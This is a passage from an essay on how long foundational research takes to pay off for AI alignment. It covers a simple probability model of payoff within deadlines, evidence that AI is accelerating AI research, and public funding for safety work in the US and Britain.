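The median lag is 40 years, but every use in the table dates from 2017 to 2021, so the lags mostly measure how long before that period each result appeared. Nobody in 1970 could have used the Bradley–Terry model to align a language model. New results now have thousands of potential users from the start, so research that starts today need not face such a discouraging delay.

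The short lags at the bottom of the table are too optimistic because the table leaves out results from 2011 and 2015 that won't prove useful until 2040, as well as results that nobody will ever use.

### The chance of a payoff in time

A simple model shows how much the lag matters. It rests on these assumptions, none of which comes from data on research projects:

- A foundational project has a 10% chance of ever contributing to an alignment method.
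- If it does contribute, the median lag, m, is 20 years.
- A useful result that nobody has applied yet has the same chance of a first use every year.

The chance of a payoff within T years is then

P = 0.1 × (1 − 2^(−T/m))

For a deadline of 15 years, this is 0.1 × (1 − 2^(−0.75)), or 4.1%. AI might shorten the lag by doing research faster. The table adds two cases in which it does, and one in which the historical median of 40 years still applies.

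| Assumption about the median lag | Within 5 years | Within 15 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years, as in the past | 0.8% | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| 20 years, with no help from AI | 1.6% | 4.1% | 7.5% |
| 15 years, if AI doubles the speed of half the process | 2.1% | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| 10 years, if AI doubles the speed of all of it | 2.9% | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The third row assumes that half of the 20 years is research and the other half is waiting for something else, such as better computers or a demand for the result. Doubling the speed of research then saves only five years. Even research ten times as fast would leave a lag of 11 years.

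Even with a 1.6% chance of producing a useful result within five years, a $1 million project is worth funding if that result would be worth more than about $63 million. A funder who expects dangerous AI within five years would still do better to support work that is likely to produce results sooner, if they can find any of similar value.

Faster research may also bring dangerous systems sooner. If AI doubles the speed of all research, so that the median lag falls from 20 years to 10 but dangerous systems arrive in 7.5 years instead of 15, the chance of a useful result in time is still 4.1%. AI improves that chance only if it speeds up safety work more than capabilities work.

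### How much AI speeds up research

The evidence on this speed-up is mixed. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the main results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

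The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, in which case even a two-year lag would be too long.

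AI agents do worse when they carry out a whole research project. In a study from July 2026, they handled the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. A second model, running in different software, failed in the same ways.

These findings are compatible, because a company can improve its models quickly by running many well-defined experiments without inventing anything fundamental. Foundational research requires both carrying out well-defined work and coming up with new ideas. AI agents have already written an enormous formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in days, so research that consists mainly of proving a stated theorem could speed up a great deal. Wright's path diagrams and Klopf's theory of neurons began with someone asking an unusual question, and there is less evidence that AI will lead to such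 questions being asked sooner.

### What public funders now pay for

*A genealogy of AI safety*, which catalogues 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, finds that funding for safety research and researchers' attention to it rarely coincide, and that one tends to follow the other by years.

In the United States, general science gets far more public money than safety does. The administration asked Congress for $3.9 billion for the NSF in the 2026 financial year, and Congress provided about $8.75 billion. The NSF's best-known AI safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, began in 2023 with $20 million, part of it from Open Philanthropy. That is about 0.2% of the agency's 2026 funding. A large cut to the NSF would therefore remove much more foundational research than any existing safety programme could replace, although only a small part of that research would matter to alignment.

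Britain has gone further in funding foundational research with alignment in mind. Besides ARIA's work on verified software, the AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from government, charities and companies. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries. It invites specialists in subjects such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science to work on alignment problems. Leech would have counted them as academics in neighbouring fields, and the grants give them the focus that Shlegeris thought they lacked.
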